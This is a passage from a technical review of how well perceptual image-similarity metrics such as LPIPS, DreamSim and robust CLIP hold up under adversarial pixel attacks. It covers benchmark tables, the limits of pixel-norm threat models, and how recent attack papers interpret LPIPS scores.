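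The table shows the percentage agreement with people on NIGHTS when an attack alters the reference picture. The last row shows the result of adding ordinary training on the human choices in NIGHTS.

| Metric | No attack | L∞, 4/255 | L2, radius 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 87.2 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| DreamSim | 96.2 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| R-LPIPS | 71.6 | 16.2 | 26.9 |
| LipSim | 85.1 | 32.8 | 53.1 |
| Robust CLIP, trained with labels | 92.3 | 81.9 | 78.5 |
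| Robust CLIP, trained without labels, then on NIGHTS | 95.3 | 85.6 | 81.6 |

Here, adversarial training raised agreement with people from 87.2% to 92.3%, although it usually lowers accuracy on clean pictures. The paper suggests that this training suppresses features that carry little meaning. The best robust version performs nearly as well as DreamSim without an attack and far better under attack.

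The results were much worse on the dataset used to train LPIPS, which consists of small patches with blur, noise and other distortions. The version trained with labels matched human judgements 74.1% of the time without an attack, but only 26.8% under the L∞ attack and 15.8% under the L2 attack. Choosing at random would give about 50%. The L2 attack is harsher on small pictures, where a radius of 3 is equivalent to changing every value by about 7/255, but this does not explain the L∞ result.

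In the content-filter test, robust CLIP trained without labels recognised 92.2% of the pornographic pictures when they were not attacked and 75.0% when they were. Further training on NIGHTS raised the rate under attack to 78.8% but lowered the rate without attack to 85.0%. Training a metric to agree more closely with people on one dataset can therefore make it worse at another task.

### The pixel norm one level up

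To define an attack on a metric, researchers must specify which altered pictures should stay a small distance from the original, and they usually do this with a pixel norm. R-LPIPS and robust CLIP are trained on attacks within an Lp ball, and LipSim's guarantee is in L2. E-LPIPS includes a pixel-difference term. Since Kettunen and colleagues measured their first attack in L2, this term could have produced some of the improvement automatically. But including all the layers and changing how the network pools its activations only reduced the distance the attack reached from 16.3 to 14.5 times the noisy copy's, so most of the gain came from the random transformations.

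Reusing the pixel norm is tolerable if the ball is small enough for every change in it to be harmless. In Sharif and colleagues' terms, the pixel bound has to be sufficient but not necessary, because the metric's learned features can recognise harmless changes outside the ball, such as small shifts. For ordinary photographs, a radius of 4/255 seems acceptable if the aim is to preserve labels. People in Laidlaw and colleagues' study seldom noticed changes of that size, and such changes would presumably alter the label they gave an image far less often.

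A perceptual metric trained to be robust within a pixel-norm ball acquires the faults of the pixel norm at larger radii. If the metric learns to ignore changes large enough to turn one handwritten digit into another, a classifier trained within the metric's ball will learn to ignore them too, even though the classifier's own training doesn't use a pixel norm.

Changes outside the pixel ball can also cause harm. Classifiers trained on L∞ changes often fail when an attacker warps the picture, and a metric trained the same way may give a harmless warp a large distance. The robust CLIP paper uses L2 attacks as a stand-in for unfamiliar threats, but L2 is another pixel norm and its ball overlaps with the L∞ ball used in training, so this test gives little information about warps.

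A metric can also resist every attack within a small pixel ball and still wrongly rate images far from the original as similar. A classifier's training adversary may find these images, because it can search the metric's whole ball, as Kettunen and colleagues' first attack did. The robust CLIP paper offers some encouraging evidence. It started from a plain grey picture and changed the pixels freely to match a photograph's features. The pictures that matched under robust CLIP resembled the photograph, while those that matched under ordinary CLIP looked like noise. These examples do not show how often such a search would still find a picture with the wrong meaning.

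Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations on Robust Perceptual Geodesics*, met the same problem while trying to explain classifiers' answers. They look for a small, meaningful change to a picture that would alter the classifier's answer. They argue that both pixel distances and the features of ordinary networks let an image generator produce adversarial examples instead, so they measure distance with the features of robust networks.

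### What recent papers infer from LPIPS

An attack can distort LPIPS distances even if it only aims to fool a classifier. appliedAI, a German AI organisation, tested this by adding changes designed for one photograph to other photographs, where most no longer fooled the classifier. If LPIPS measured only visibility, the changes should have scored about the same on all the photographs. When LPIPS and the attacked classifier both used VGG, the changes scored clearly higher on the photographs they were designed for. With AlexNet, this difference nearly disappeared for L∞ attacks but remained for attacks that move brightness between pixels. appliedAI concluded that comparing different kinds of attack still requires surveys of people.

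In *RAID*, Eddoubi, Ricker and colleagues (2025) published 216,000 adversarial images for testing detectors of AI-generated images. The average LPIPS distance from the originals was 0.09 for changes of up to 8/255, 0.24 for 16/255 and 0.40 for 32/255. Eddoubi and colleagues treat these figures as measured distortion and explicitly decline to call the changes imperceptible.

Shirian, Vadaei and Hemmat (2026), in *How Much Do $\ell_1$ Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?*, limited how much an L1 attack could change any single colour value. At some limits, the altered pictures had lower LPIPS and DISTS distances. They checked this on pictures where the attack succeeded both with and without the limit, so that a different selection of pictures could not explain the result. They also claim only that the measured distortion was lower, not that people would fail to see the changes.

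Some researchers are less cautious. In *DASH*, Nafi, Rahaman and colleagues (2025) combined ten standard attacks, weighting them to fool the classifier while keeping SSIM high. They used SSIM, LPIPS and a third automatic score to measure whether people would notice the changes. Against one CIFAR-100 network, their pictures had an average SSIM of 0.94, compared with 0.83 for a rival method. But their method maximised SSIM directly, so a high SSIM mainly shows that the optimisation worked. The LPIPS results are more independent but still do not replace asking people.

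*Score-based Black-box Attack via Adversarial Condition Guided Diffusion Model* (November 2026) still said that deep-feature similarity, as measured by LPIPS and DISTS, follows human judgements. The OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI* lists LPIPS as a way to measure how similar a system's outputs remain under adversarial attack. LPIPS is safer to use for this purpose when the attacker has no reason to influence the LPIPS distance and the attacked system does not share LPIPS's underlying network.
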